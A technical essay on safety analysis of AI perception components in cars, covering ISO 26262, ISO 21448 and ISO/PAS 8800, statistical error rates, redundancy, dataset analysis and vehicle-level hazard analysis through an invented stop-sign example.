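# Safety analysis of AI components in road vehicles when errors are statistical

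## Systematic faults, random failures and the errors of a trained network

Safety analysis of a road vehicle means finding out, before the vehicle goes on sale, how its behaviour could injure someone, how likely that is, and which measures would make it unlikely enough. The main standard for a car's electronics and software is *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from the older and more general IEC 61508 and published the first edition in 2011. The standard covers both mistakes that people build into a product and parts that break.

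Self-driving cars also contain neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting them to examples, so no programmer writes the rules. However carefully people make a network, it gives wrong answers on a small share of its inputs. When this happens, nothing has broken, and usually nobody can trace the error to a faulty line of code.

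In an invented example, an automated car has a camera behind the windscreen. One program scales and corrects each image, a network marks any stop sign it finds, and a second program confirms a sign once the network has marked it in enough images. The driving software then brakes the car. The trained network and the two programs form the AI component, and the vehicle system that uses their output is the encompassing system. The hazard, meaning vehicle behaviour that could harm someone, is that the car drives past a stop sign without stopping. The manufacturer freezes the network's weights before release, so the network does not learn on the road.

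### Broken parts and built-in faults

If a solder joint in a camera cracks after four years, that is a random hardware failure. Under the ISO 26262 definition, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reproduces, such failures occur at unpredictable times but follow a probability distribution, so a manufacturer with a hundred thousand cameras can count how many fail. In the simplest model, the failure rate λ is constant, and the probability that a part fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). As an illustration, a rate of one failure in ten million hours gives a probability of about 0.0008 over a vehicle life of 8,000 hours, or about 80 of the hundred thousand cameras.

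Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, points out that the failure rate is constant only if the maker has eliminated early failures, for instance by running parts for a while before delivery, and someone replaces the parts before wear sets in. Handbooks and field records supply the rates, and ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for the hardware as a whole.

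A systematic fault has a definite cause in the specification, design or production. Suppose a programmer enters a distance in feet where the braking software expects metres. Every car with that software version then has the fault, and it appears whenever the same conditions recur. Only a change to the design, the process or the documentation removes it. Hardware can have systematic faults, such as a wrongly drawn circuit, as well as random ones. Software does not wear out, so ISO 26262 considers only systematic faults in software.

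For systematic faults, ISO 26262 prescribes methods instead of a failure rate. The analyst first rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could happen, and how well a driver could prevent them. These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), and higher levels call for more demanding methods. Graceful degradation, in which a system continues with reduced function after a fault, is "highly recommended" at ASIL C and D. Independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended at ASIL D.

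The standards rely on process because engineers cannot calculate how much a given measure reduces risk. Schäbe describes the standards' lists of measures as compilations of expert experience, meant to make systematic failures so rare that engineers can neglect them in comparison with random failures. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) judge in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that no broadly accepted method yet exists for statistically validating software reliability. When software meets ASIL D, an assessor knows a good deal about how it was developed but has no figure for how often it fails.

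*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where trained components do not fit the standard's first edition. One basic mismatch is with the development model, in which engineers write a complete specification and verify each refinement against it. For a trained component, a training set replaces part of that specification, and a training set is necessarily incomplete. People cannot always write the part that the training set replaces. Salay and colleagues asked, for example, what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A stop sign is easier to specify because road authorities define its shape, colour and lettering, but nobody has specified every way a faded, tilted or half-hidden sign can look in an image.

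In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay and colleagues also checked the 34 techniques that the standard listed for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to a trained component at all. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a set of weights. Other techniques carried over well, such as fault injection, which engineers can perform on a network by breaking its links or changing its weights at random. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO relax the demand for a complete specification for functions that have to perceive their surroundings. They wanted fault tolerance to be mandatory at high ASILs because they doubted that more training data alone would ever bring the error rate low enough. The list of main changes in the 2018 edition includes motorcycles and semiconductors but not machine learning.

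### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO (2022) addressed the gap in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers cars that do something dangerous even though everything works as built. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption, and its introduction explicitly mentions machine learning.

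Its central term is functional insufficiency, which comes in two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or weakness in what the engineers specified, such as ISO's example of an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. Either can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, meaning a specific circumstance on the road, turns it into hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's illustrations, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The poor accuracy of perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition.

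For the stop-sign car, the chain of events might run as follows. The sun is low behind the sign. The network performs poorly on dark shapes against a bright sky and fails to detect the sign. No other element compensates, perhaps because the map shows no stop sign at this junction. The hazard is that the car drives on without stopping. Harm follows only if somebody is crossing and neither party avoids the collision. ISO treats these links separately because an analyst can break the chain at any of them.

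The same missed sign can have quite different origins, and the origin decides what the analyst does about it:

| Why the car misses the sign | Class of cause | Standard | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solder joint in the camera cracks | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 | A failure rate, checked against a numerical limit |
| A programming mistake discards some images | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 | Development methods set by the ASIL; correction of the fault |
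| The specification omits a sign used in one region | Insufficiency of specification | ISO 21448 | A fuller specification, or a ban on use in that region |
| The network misses a sign against low sun | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 | Improvement or restriction, then an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Real causes do not always fit one category. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in cameras, radars and similar sensors, places hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental ones such as fog under ISO 21448, but it also lists mixed cases. A cracked lens is a hardware failure, but it lets in moisture, which damages the image. A camera that has drifted out of alignment with age could go under either standard, depending on the analysis.

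ISO 21448 also uses numbers where ISO 26262 has none. Its acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the vehicle may not exceed, can be a rate, such as a number of accidents per kilometre, which the developer derives from traffic statistics. To compare a network with such a rate, an analyst needs to know how often the network errs, but it is not obvious that fixed software has an error frequency at all.

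### Where the chance comes in

A network with frozen weights returns the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it receives exactly the same image. If the stop-sign network misses a particular image once, it will miss that image every time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a NASA study of a detector for no-entry signs at airports, concludes that the errors of such a model are systematic.

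The randomness in a network's errors comes from the road. Nobody can predict which image the camera will deliver at the next junction, since the light, the dirt on a sign and the position of a parked lorry all vary. The network is wrong on some of these images, and because they turn up at unpredictable moments, so do the errors. Ordinary software faults behave in the same way, and Schäbe notes that systematic failures in general have a fixed cause that the surroundings trigger at random. For conventional software, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) models a program as a deterministic mapping with random inputs and, provided failures are rare and independent, treats them with the mathematics of random events.

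Pai puts the idea into a formula. Let P(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and let w(x) equal 1 if the model gives a wrong answer on x and 0 if it gives the right one. Then

P(wrong) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.) In words: take every input on which the model is wrong and add up how often each occurs. The first factor belongs to the network and contains no chance whatever. The second is the input distribution, and it belongs to the world. Pai goes on to prove that for a yes-or-no classifier this sum equals the generalisation error, the machine-learning term for the expected error on new data when every mistake counts as one. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had earlier equated the same sum with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508.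 Two professions had thus been measuring one quantity under different names.

Nobody can list every image a camera might take, but an analyst can work through the sum in groups. Suppose, as an illustration, that the stop-sign network errs on 0.1% of day images and 2% of night images, and that 10% of the images it meets in use come from the night. Its error rate is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

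Now a delivery company buys the cars and runs them late, so that the night share rises to 40%:

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%.

The rate has almost tripled, from about one image in 345 to one in 116, only because P(x) has changed. The network is the same, so it is still right and wrong on exactly the same images as before.

Some safety engineers object to assigning a failure probability to a trained component at all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of component failures, were developed for hardware and assume that parts fail randomly at measured rates. Software fails systematically. Khlaaf considers measuring it as if it failed randomly technically infeasible and of little use in uncovering the design problems behind the failures. *Integrating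 Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) takes the opposite view. Standards set probability targets for a safety function as a whole, and any remaining systematic faults add to that function's actual failure rate. Such faults are very likely to remain in a trained component, and methods exist for estimating how often inputs will activate them.

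Khlaaf is right about what an error rate leaves out. The figure of 0.29% does not show that more than two thirds of the errors happen at night, and an analyst who looked only at that figure would have no reason to ask why. But Pai's calculation requires only a model that is wrong on some inputs and a distribution from which the inputs are drawn, so it applies even if no parts age and the model is deterministic. An analyst needs the rate to judge whether the risk is tolerable and the causes to know what to change.

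Sometimes no such distribution exists. Schäbe gives the hacker as a case where probability can no longer be used, and the same is true of a person who sticks tape on a stop sign to fool cars. That person chooses the input deliberately, so past frequencies don't predict it. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

### What changes in the analysis

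ISO 26262 assumes that engineers who find a fault in conventional software will correct it. Werling and colleagues, who drew on experience with BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road, call this the standard's most significant constraint for automated driving. Their example is a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and enough testing will always reveal violations. The developers of the stop-sign network can add the images it missed and train it again, but retraining changes weights that all its other answers also depend on. Salay and colleagues warned that retraining can produce a structurally different network, so that parts of an earlier safety assessment no longer apply. Some share of errors will remain, and the analyst has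 to judge whether it is tolerable.

Redundancy, the standard remedy for unreliable parts, also needs rethinking. Running the same program in step on two processors, with a circuit comparing their outputs, is a good way to catch a random failure in either one. But if both processors run the same stop-sign network on an image it gets wrong, they produce the same wrong answer and the comparison detects nothing. Treating the copies as independent would give a joint error rate of 0.29% × 0.29%, or roughly one image in 119,000, when the true rate is still one in 345. In ISO 26262 terms this is a common cause failure, in which a single event or root cause makes several elements fail. Salay and colleagues therefore proposed redundant recognisers with different models and different training sets. This helps only to the extent that the recognisers make errors on different images.

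Every error rate depends on the distribution of inputs. A team that tests the network on equal numbers of day and night images will measure 1.05%, which is correct for the test set but wrong for both fleets above. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured rate stays sensitive to how often difficult situations really occur. Developers can partly correct for this by choosing test inputs that reflect the expected mix in the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the function is meant to work). Pai adds that the distribution may drift over the years, and a rate is constant only for as long as the distribution is. The distribution can also change simply because a car's owner starts working a different shift.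 Hardware failure rates have a similar weakness, since a part under a heavier load fails sooner.

At an error rate of one image in 345, the misses come in runs, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. If low sun hides the sign in one frame, it will very probably hide it in the next. Pai concedes that the images in a video stream are not independent. A long run of misses at one junction is far more dangerous than the same number scattered over a month.

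### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. Werling and colleagues give a pedestrian stepping into the lane as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because collecting more records does not make such an event less likely. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the exact diameter of the car's wheels, which the car needs to compute its speed. The car's estimates of the diameters are poor just after it starts and improve with every measurement.

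Both kinds occur in the stop-sign example. Chance determines whether the next sign appears by day or by night, but how sure we can be that the error rate at night is 2% depends on how much data we have. If that figure comes from 20 misses in 1,000 night images, the true rate could easily be 1.5% or 2.5%, whereas 2,000 misses in 100,000 images would leave little doubt. The extra images would not change how many signs the car misses, but they would allow a much better estimate of that number.

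The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one describes the situation. Whether the network errs on a single stored image involves no chance, since anyone can run the network and see. If the same image is described only as "some night image with a stop sign in it", the probability of error is 2%, and analysts treat that as chance. Werling and colleagues accept that the line can be hard to draw but do not consider the distinction very important, because probability theory handles both kinds in the same calculation. It does matter for deciding what to do next. A large epistemic part is a reason to collect more data. If most of the risk is aleatoric, more data will not help, and the developers have to change the system or restrict where it drives.

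### One framework or two

Even if a network's errors have systematic causes, ISO keeps the insufficiencies behind them separate from systematic faults under ISO 26262 because the remedies differ. The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. But searching for triggering conditions, testing across many scenarios and monitoring the fleet after release help a network that performs poorly against the sun more than code reviews and ASIL-graded methods, which do little for it. ISO regards the two standards as complementary and allows engineers to draw on both when they write requirements.

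Werling and colleagues think the separation does harm in highly automated cars. Two frameworks mean two sets of documents to keep consistent, with some duplicated work and some gaps in responsibility. The split also leaves ISO 26262 unable to handle uncertainty in perception. They report that they could not work out how to use its methods to validate a safety concept when the sensors are noisy. They do not think this is solved by ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification that extends both standards to AI.

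They do not object to the split where a human is driving, as with a lane-keeping assistant. A simple limiter, with no perception in it, stops the system from ever steering violently, and engineers can develop that limiter under ISO 26262 to ASIL D. The system can still drift gently out of the lane, but an attentive driver corrects this. A tolerable rate for such drifting might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which road tests can demonstrate under ISO 21448. Without an attentive driver, this division between the standards no longer works, because the perception system must then be free of dangerous faults and also perform extremely well.

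Werling and colleagues instead begin with a single hazard analysis that ignores causes. A programming error, a flipped bit in memory and a misclassified image can all make the car brake unnecessarily, and the danger to the people in the car behind is the same. One safety concept then covers all the causes. After that, they treat each type of cause separately, using the process measures of ISO 26262 for software faults, failure rates for random hardware failures, and random variables in a simulation of the whole car for performance insufficiencies. They agree with ISO that different causes need different measures, but they would separate the causes later in the analysis.

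Their case on that narrower question is good, though it rests on one product. They describe the framework behind a car that drove itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and won regulatory approval, which is evidence that a joint analysis can work. They did not compare it with a project that kept the standards apart, so the savings they expect are a matter of judgment. The stop-sign example suggests another reason to start jointly. If separate teams handle faults and insufficiencies, and each allows itself the whole tolerable rate of missed signs, the car may miss twice as many as intended.

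ISO is keeping the two standards separate for now. A draft of Part 7 for the third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* still excludes from its scope the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. Omnex (2026), a consultancy that follows the revision, expects publication in the second quarter of 2028.

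## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a safety analysis

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a car that use AI. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a form it uses when an industry needs guidance before experts are ready to agree on a full International Standard. The 172-page document costs 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview consists mainly of the table of contents and the introduction. Most of what is publicly known about the inner clauses comes from their headings and from paraphrases by engineers who have worked with them, so a team that has to show conformity needs the full text.

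ISO/PAS 8800 applies only if engineers have given the AI a safety requirement. They may do so because the AI performs the function itself, as the stop-sign network does, or because it serves as a safety mechanism, such as a second network that checks whether dirt is blocking the camera. A network that recommends music has no safety requirement, so the document does not apply to it. The document covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by the AI's inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

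ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers of each product to write an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. The safety analysis supplies part of that evidence. The document does not set detailed requirements for what makes an AI component safe enough because, according to its introduction, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast.

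### Where the analysis begins

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states, "Hazard analysis and risk analysis are beyond the scope of this document." ISO leaves both to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or to more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving, which was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the planned title of ISO/TS 5083, which covers cybersecurity as well as safety.

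A team that starts with ISO/PAS 8800 can therefore do everything in it and still overlook a hazard. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis of the stop-sign car lists only one hazard, driving past a stop sign without stopping. The network receives a requirement about missed signs but none about false ones, such as a round red advertisement that it mistakes for a stop sign. The developers can reduce misses by making the network report signs more readily, but it will then also report more signs that do not exist. The network does better on every measured requirement while the car brakes for advertisements more often, and the component's analysis omits the danger to the traffic behind it.

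Before using ISO/PAS 8800, an analyst also has to decide which parts of the system need it. The first step in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, is to establish where ISO 26262 still applies unchanged and where it needs the AI-specific changes. In the stop-sign car, the program that corrects the image and the program that confirms a sign are ordinary software, so ISO 26262's software methods still suit them. The network and the AI component as a whole come under ISO/PAS 8800. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, ISO divided that comparison between Part 4 of ISO 26262, on the system level, and Part 6, on software.

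ISO/PAS 8800 notes that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology. This technology corresponds to Class I in ISO/IEC TR 5469, although ISO/PAS 8800 does not use that report's classes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions across all industries and classifies AI technologies by the complexity of the problem and how well existing standards apply. ISO 26262 might be sufficient for a decision tree with twenty branches, for example, because an engineer can read and check every branch, which nobody can do with the stop-sign network.

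ISO 21448 does not always apply either. It covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so the stop-sign car needs it along with ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. It does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, although ISO/PAS 8800 does. The battery study used only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because its system has no complex sensors.

### From root causes to measurable requirements

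ISO/PAS 8800 uses a causal model of how insufficiencies arise in an AI system to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. Clause 6.7 sets out a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety.

In the low-sun example, such a chain might begin with a training set that has very few images of signs against a low sun. That gap leaves the network weak on such images, and the missed sign is the AI error. An analyst can trace the chain forward from a gap in the data to its possible effect on the road, or backward from a dangerous event to the data.

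Errors that look alike in a machine-learning test can differ greatly in their effect on safety. If the network misses a sign on a side road that the car is not using, nothing happens. If it draws the box around a sign slightly too wide, the car still stops. But if it misses a sign 30 metres ahead in the car's own lane, someone can be killed. Ordinary accuracy scores count both misses equally, so an analyst needs to classify errors by their effect before deciding which to count.

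Clause 9 covers how to derive safety requirements for the AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends: functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, safety-related properties of AI, safety analyses of the AI system, and insufficiencies found during operation. The last two exist only after somebody has built and examined a first version. Engineers therefore repeat the derivation, returning to the requirements when they find a new weakness through analysis.

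Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary from a company that sells safety-analysis software, describes two directions for this work. Engineers work top-down by carrying the results of vehicle-level analyses to the component, and bottom-up by going through general properties of trained models, such as robustness to small changes in the input, and asking which of them the function needs. The summary lists hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) among the top-down techniques. HARA is still outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, because the work relies on the analyses that engineers carry out under the two older standards.

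In an invented example, the vehicle-level team requires the AI component to report a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. This requirement is not yet specific enough to test. The developers first describe the input space: the sun's height, rain, the tilt of the sign, dirt, and distances of up to 80 metres. They then choose a metric, such as the share of stop signs that the component has not confirmed by the time the car is 40 metres from the line, and a threshold, such as one sign in 10,000. The metric counts signs instead of images because misses cluster in consecutive images. The headings of Clause 9 include the refinement of the input space and the design of metrics and thresholds, but the threshold of one in 10,000 has to be derived from the tolerable risk of the whole car.

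### The data need their own analysis

In conventional software, engineers look for faults in the specification, the design and the code. A network also inherits faults from its training data. The section on dataset safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 is about six pages long, the same length as the whole clause on the safety analysis of AI systems. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the document recommends analysing a dataset at the requirements, design and implementation stages.

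The stage at which a mistake enters affects how easy it is to find later. Suppose the dataset requirements for the stop-sign network leave out the hand-held signs that road workers use. The design team plans no such images, the collection team gathers none, and a reviewer who compares the finished dataset with its requirements finds nothing missing. Only an analysis of the requirements, or a test with images from another source, can reveal the gap.

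*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* discusses four methods for the task. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts combine each intended property of the data with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the stop-sign data, "no" might lead them to the hand-held signs, "less" to a shortage of night images, and "wrong" to images that an annotator labelled incorrectly. The method helps a group think of deviations that no checklist contains. However, it takes a lot of work, its results depend on which experts take part, and it gives no numbers. Experts can establish that night images are scarce, but they need a test to measure how much the scarcity raises the error rate.

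### Analysing the AI system

Clause 13 is the part of ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly about safety analysis. Its headings cover scope, analysis based on test results, techniques, and work products (the documents a team must produce). In its list of what the document adds to earlier standards, ISO describes the approach as "focused on insufficiencies". Because of this focus, an analyst still needs the methods of ISO 26262 for a cracked solder joint or a programming mistake.

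Ansys lists fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), event trees, HAZOP, Bayesian networks and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) among the techniques in the clause, and the list is not exhaustive. Engineers used nearly all of these long before cars had neural networks. The part on techniques is only about two pages long, so it can help a team choose a technique but is too short to teach one.

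Ansys' workflow applies FMEA, fault trees and STPA, and treats the AI component as a black box. This works well for tracing how a missed sign affects the rest of the car, because the analyst needs to know only that the component can miss a sign, report one that is not there, or report one too late. It does not explain why the network misses signs. The analyst needs the dataset analysis and the test results for that.

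The use of test results is the larger change from older practice. Engineers can predict from a circuit diagram what happens if a resistor fails, but they cannot predict from a million weights that low sun will cause errors, so they have to look at what the network got wrong. Suppose the stop-sign network misses 10 of 10,000 day images and 200 of 10,000 night images. An analyst finds oncoming headlights close to the sign in 150 of the 200 night misses, and then needs to know how common such headlights are in the test set. If 1,500 of the night images contain them, the network misses 10% of those images and only about 0.6% of the other 8,500. Headlights near the sign are then a strong candidate for a triggering condition, and the developers can collect more images of that kind, change the camera's exposure or have the car slow down when another sensor detects glare.

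Such an analysis can only reveal errors that occur on the test set. If the test set contains no snow, the analyst learns nothing about how the network performs in snow. Techniques that begin with the function or the data are useful here because an expert can consider snow before anyone has collected images of signs in it.

Annex E works through an example of STPA, which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular situation, including cases where the controller should give a command but does not. In the August 2024 draft, the example follows the usual four steps: defining the purpose and scope, modelling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and identifying the scenarios that could cause them. It then covers safety measures. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British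 standards body BSI, presents a complete application to an object detector, from requirements to verification.

### After the car is on sale

Clause 14 extends the analysis into the vehicle's years of use. ISO provides for collecting field data, re-evaluating the risk and taking countermeasures, which can include retraining. A retrained model must go through validation and approval again before deployment. The manufacturer must also re-examine the assurance argument periodically, not only after an accident. According to Ansys, this serves to check the uncertainties that remained at release, discover unexpected behaviour and detect early when operating conditions drift.

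Drift is the hardest of these to notice without a plan. For example, the delivery company's late shifts raised the error rate without any change to the software. A manufacturer that records only accidents might take a long time to notice this, but one that also records when its cars drive could notice it within weeks.

The full sequence of work spans several standards. The inputs and outputs below are described in plain words rather than by ISO's names for its work products.

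| Task | Governing standard | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hazards and rate their risk | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving | The function and its operational design domain | Hazards with their risk ratings |
| Set the acceptable risk | ISO 21448 | Traffic statistics | An acceptance criterion for the vehicle |
| Break the criterion down to components | ISO 21448, which gives little method | The acceptance criterion and the design of the car | A safety requirement for the AI component, with an error rate |
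| Derive AI safety requirements | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 9 | The allocated requirement, the input space and earlier analyses | Metrics and thresholds that a team can test |
| Analyse the datasets | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 11.4.3 | The requirements, design and implementation of each dataset | Gaps and labelling errors to correct |
| Analyse the AI system | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 13 | The architecture, the requirements and the test results | Possible errors, their causes and effects, and new measures |
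| Analyse random hardware failures | ISO 26262 | Failure rates of the parts | A comparison with the numerical limits |
| Re-examine the risk in use | ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 14 | Field data and incidents | A revised risk estimate and countermeasures |

### The missing risk target

The third row of the table is the weak point. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the vehicle's acceptance criterion into verifiable performance requirements, such as error rates, and assign them to the AI component. They argue that this has not happened for cars that drive without an attentive driver. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the criterion down this way but is vague about how to do it. It only mentions the two methods they consider essential: simulating the car in a large number of randomly drawn situations, and sensitivity analysis, which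 measures how strongly each uncertain quantity affects the result.

Ansys lists validation targets among the things a team needs at the start of the AI safety work, and refers to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for them.

ISO has good reason to place the breakdown outside a document about AI. To derive a tolerable share of missed signs from a tolerable number of accidents, an analyst has to know how often the car meets a stop sign, how often the map would reveal a miss, and how often somebody is crossing. These frequencies are not properties of the network, and its developers cannot supply them. The analyst would need the same calculation if a conventional program recognised the signs. Werling and colleagues similarly found that the statistical methods in their own framework are largely independent of whether a component uses machine learning.

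Their criticism is also limited to cars in which the driver is allowed to look away. They build on ISO/PAS 8800 themselves, particularly on its shift of attention from the implementation to data and tools. Their survey of standards does not discuss ISO/TS 5083, which ISO refers to for automated driving.

They are still right that the gap exists, although it lies more in ISO 21448 than in ISO/PAS 8800. A team without a target can be tempted to measure its network's current performance and record that as the requirement, so the network passes and the documents look complete. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the calculation that derives the component's threshold from the vehicle's acceptance criterion.

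### Standards and rules in late 2026

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two earlier plans to continue it as a multi-part PAS. On 7 October it registered two parts of a full International Standard instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set a safety life cycle and general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Both registered parts are still at the registration stage, so neither imposes requirements on analysts yet.

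ISO's working group on AI safety in vehicles also began two technical reports on 2 June 2026, both listed by DIN. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) is meant to show how to apply the specification. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) bears more directly on the choice of thresholds.

Another international project aims to set the missing target. The Chinese news report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) announced it in September. Chinese and US experts lead it jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that the standard would set quantitative indicators and cover the whole process from safety analysis to monitoring in operation. The analysis is to trace failure modes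 and how they cause hazards over the entire life cycle, and to turn the findings into requirements for the architecture, model, hardware and datasets. Li put the failure rate for autonomous driving at no more than one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers must divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

The report gives no project number, so it is unclear whether the project belongs to the new ISO 8800 series. It also doesn't define failure, so it is unclear which events the figure includes. At one failure in 10,000 hours, a car driven for an illustrative 8,000 hours would have 0.8 failures on average, and at a constant rate about 55% of cars would have at least one. No authority could accept that if a failure were a crash with injuries. Li presumably meant something milder, such as an error that a driver or another part of the car usually catches. Until the project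 defines failure, nobody can sensibly divide the figure among subsystems.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is to have a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* (2024) is subtitled "Requirements". ISO/IEC registered it in May 2024, together with a part for guidance and a part for examples. In June 2026 Ansys still listed ISO 22440 as upcoming and expected it to strengthen the ISO/PAS 8800 clause on confidence in software tools.

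Two further texts carry legal weight. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), it requires manufacturers to have safety management processes, document the product's safety, test and validate the complete system, and manage safety once the vehicles are on the road. It also sets out how to audit these requirements, so a safety analysis has to convince an outside auditor as well as the manufacturer's own engineers. The article mentions no technique or error rate.

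China followed in August with a mandatory national standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where the car drives but a person must take over on request, and at Level 4, where the car does not rely on a person to take over. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must assure safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, so the safety analysis has to cover the monitor misclassifying a sleeping driver as awake.

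## Hazard analysis and risk assessment at vehicle level

The team has to establish what the stop-sign network's errors can do on the road before anyone can decide how often it may err. ISO 26262 assigns this task to the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in Part 3, after the definition of the function and before the first safety concept. In the HARA, the team considers only the behaviour of the whole car. Engineers examine cameras, networks and brakes later, when they look for causes.

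### From the function to its hazards

A HARA starts from a description of what the function does, where it works and what its limits are. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Lindland, 2025) gives such a description for an emergency braking system. The system is active in any forward gear and off in neutral, for instance in a car wash. It is not meant to handle impacts from the side. It must give way if the driver accelerates or brakes after it has intervened.

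An invented definition for the stop-sign car might read: "The car drives itself in towns at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, and nobody inside has to watch the road. At a stop sign, it stops at the line, waits until the junction is clear and drives on." This definition describes a Level 4 car.

Gaps in the definition carry over into the HARA. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the definition does not require the car to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, and no safety requirement follows. The same would happen with road workers' hand-held signs if the definition covered only fixed signs.

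The team then derives hazards with guide words, as in a HAZOP. Lindland uses seven: omission, excessive, incomplete, erratic, uneven, too late and too soon. It is rare for all of them to fit one function on one stretch of road. For "halt at the line of a stop sign", six give something useful:

| Guide word | Behaviour of the car |
|---|---|
| Omission | It enters the junction without stopping |
| Excessive | It also stops where there is no stop sign |
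| Incomplete | It slows down but rolls over the line |
| Erratic | It brakes, releases and brakes again |
| Too late | It stops with its front in the crossing lane |
| Too soon | It stops far from the line, where nobody behind expects it |

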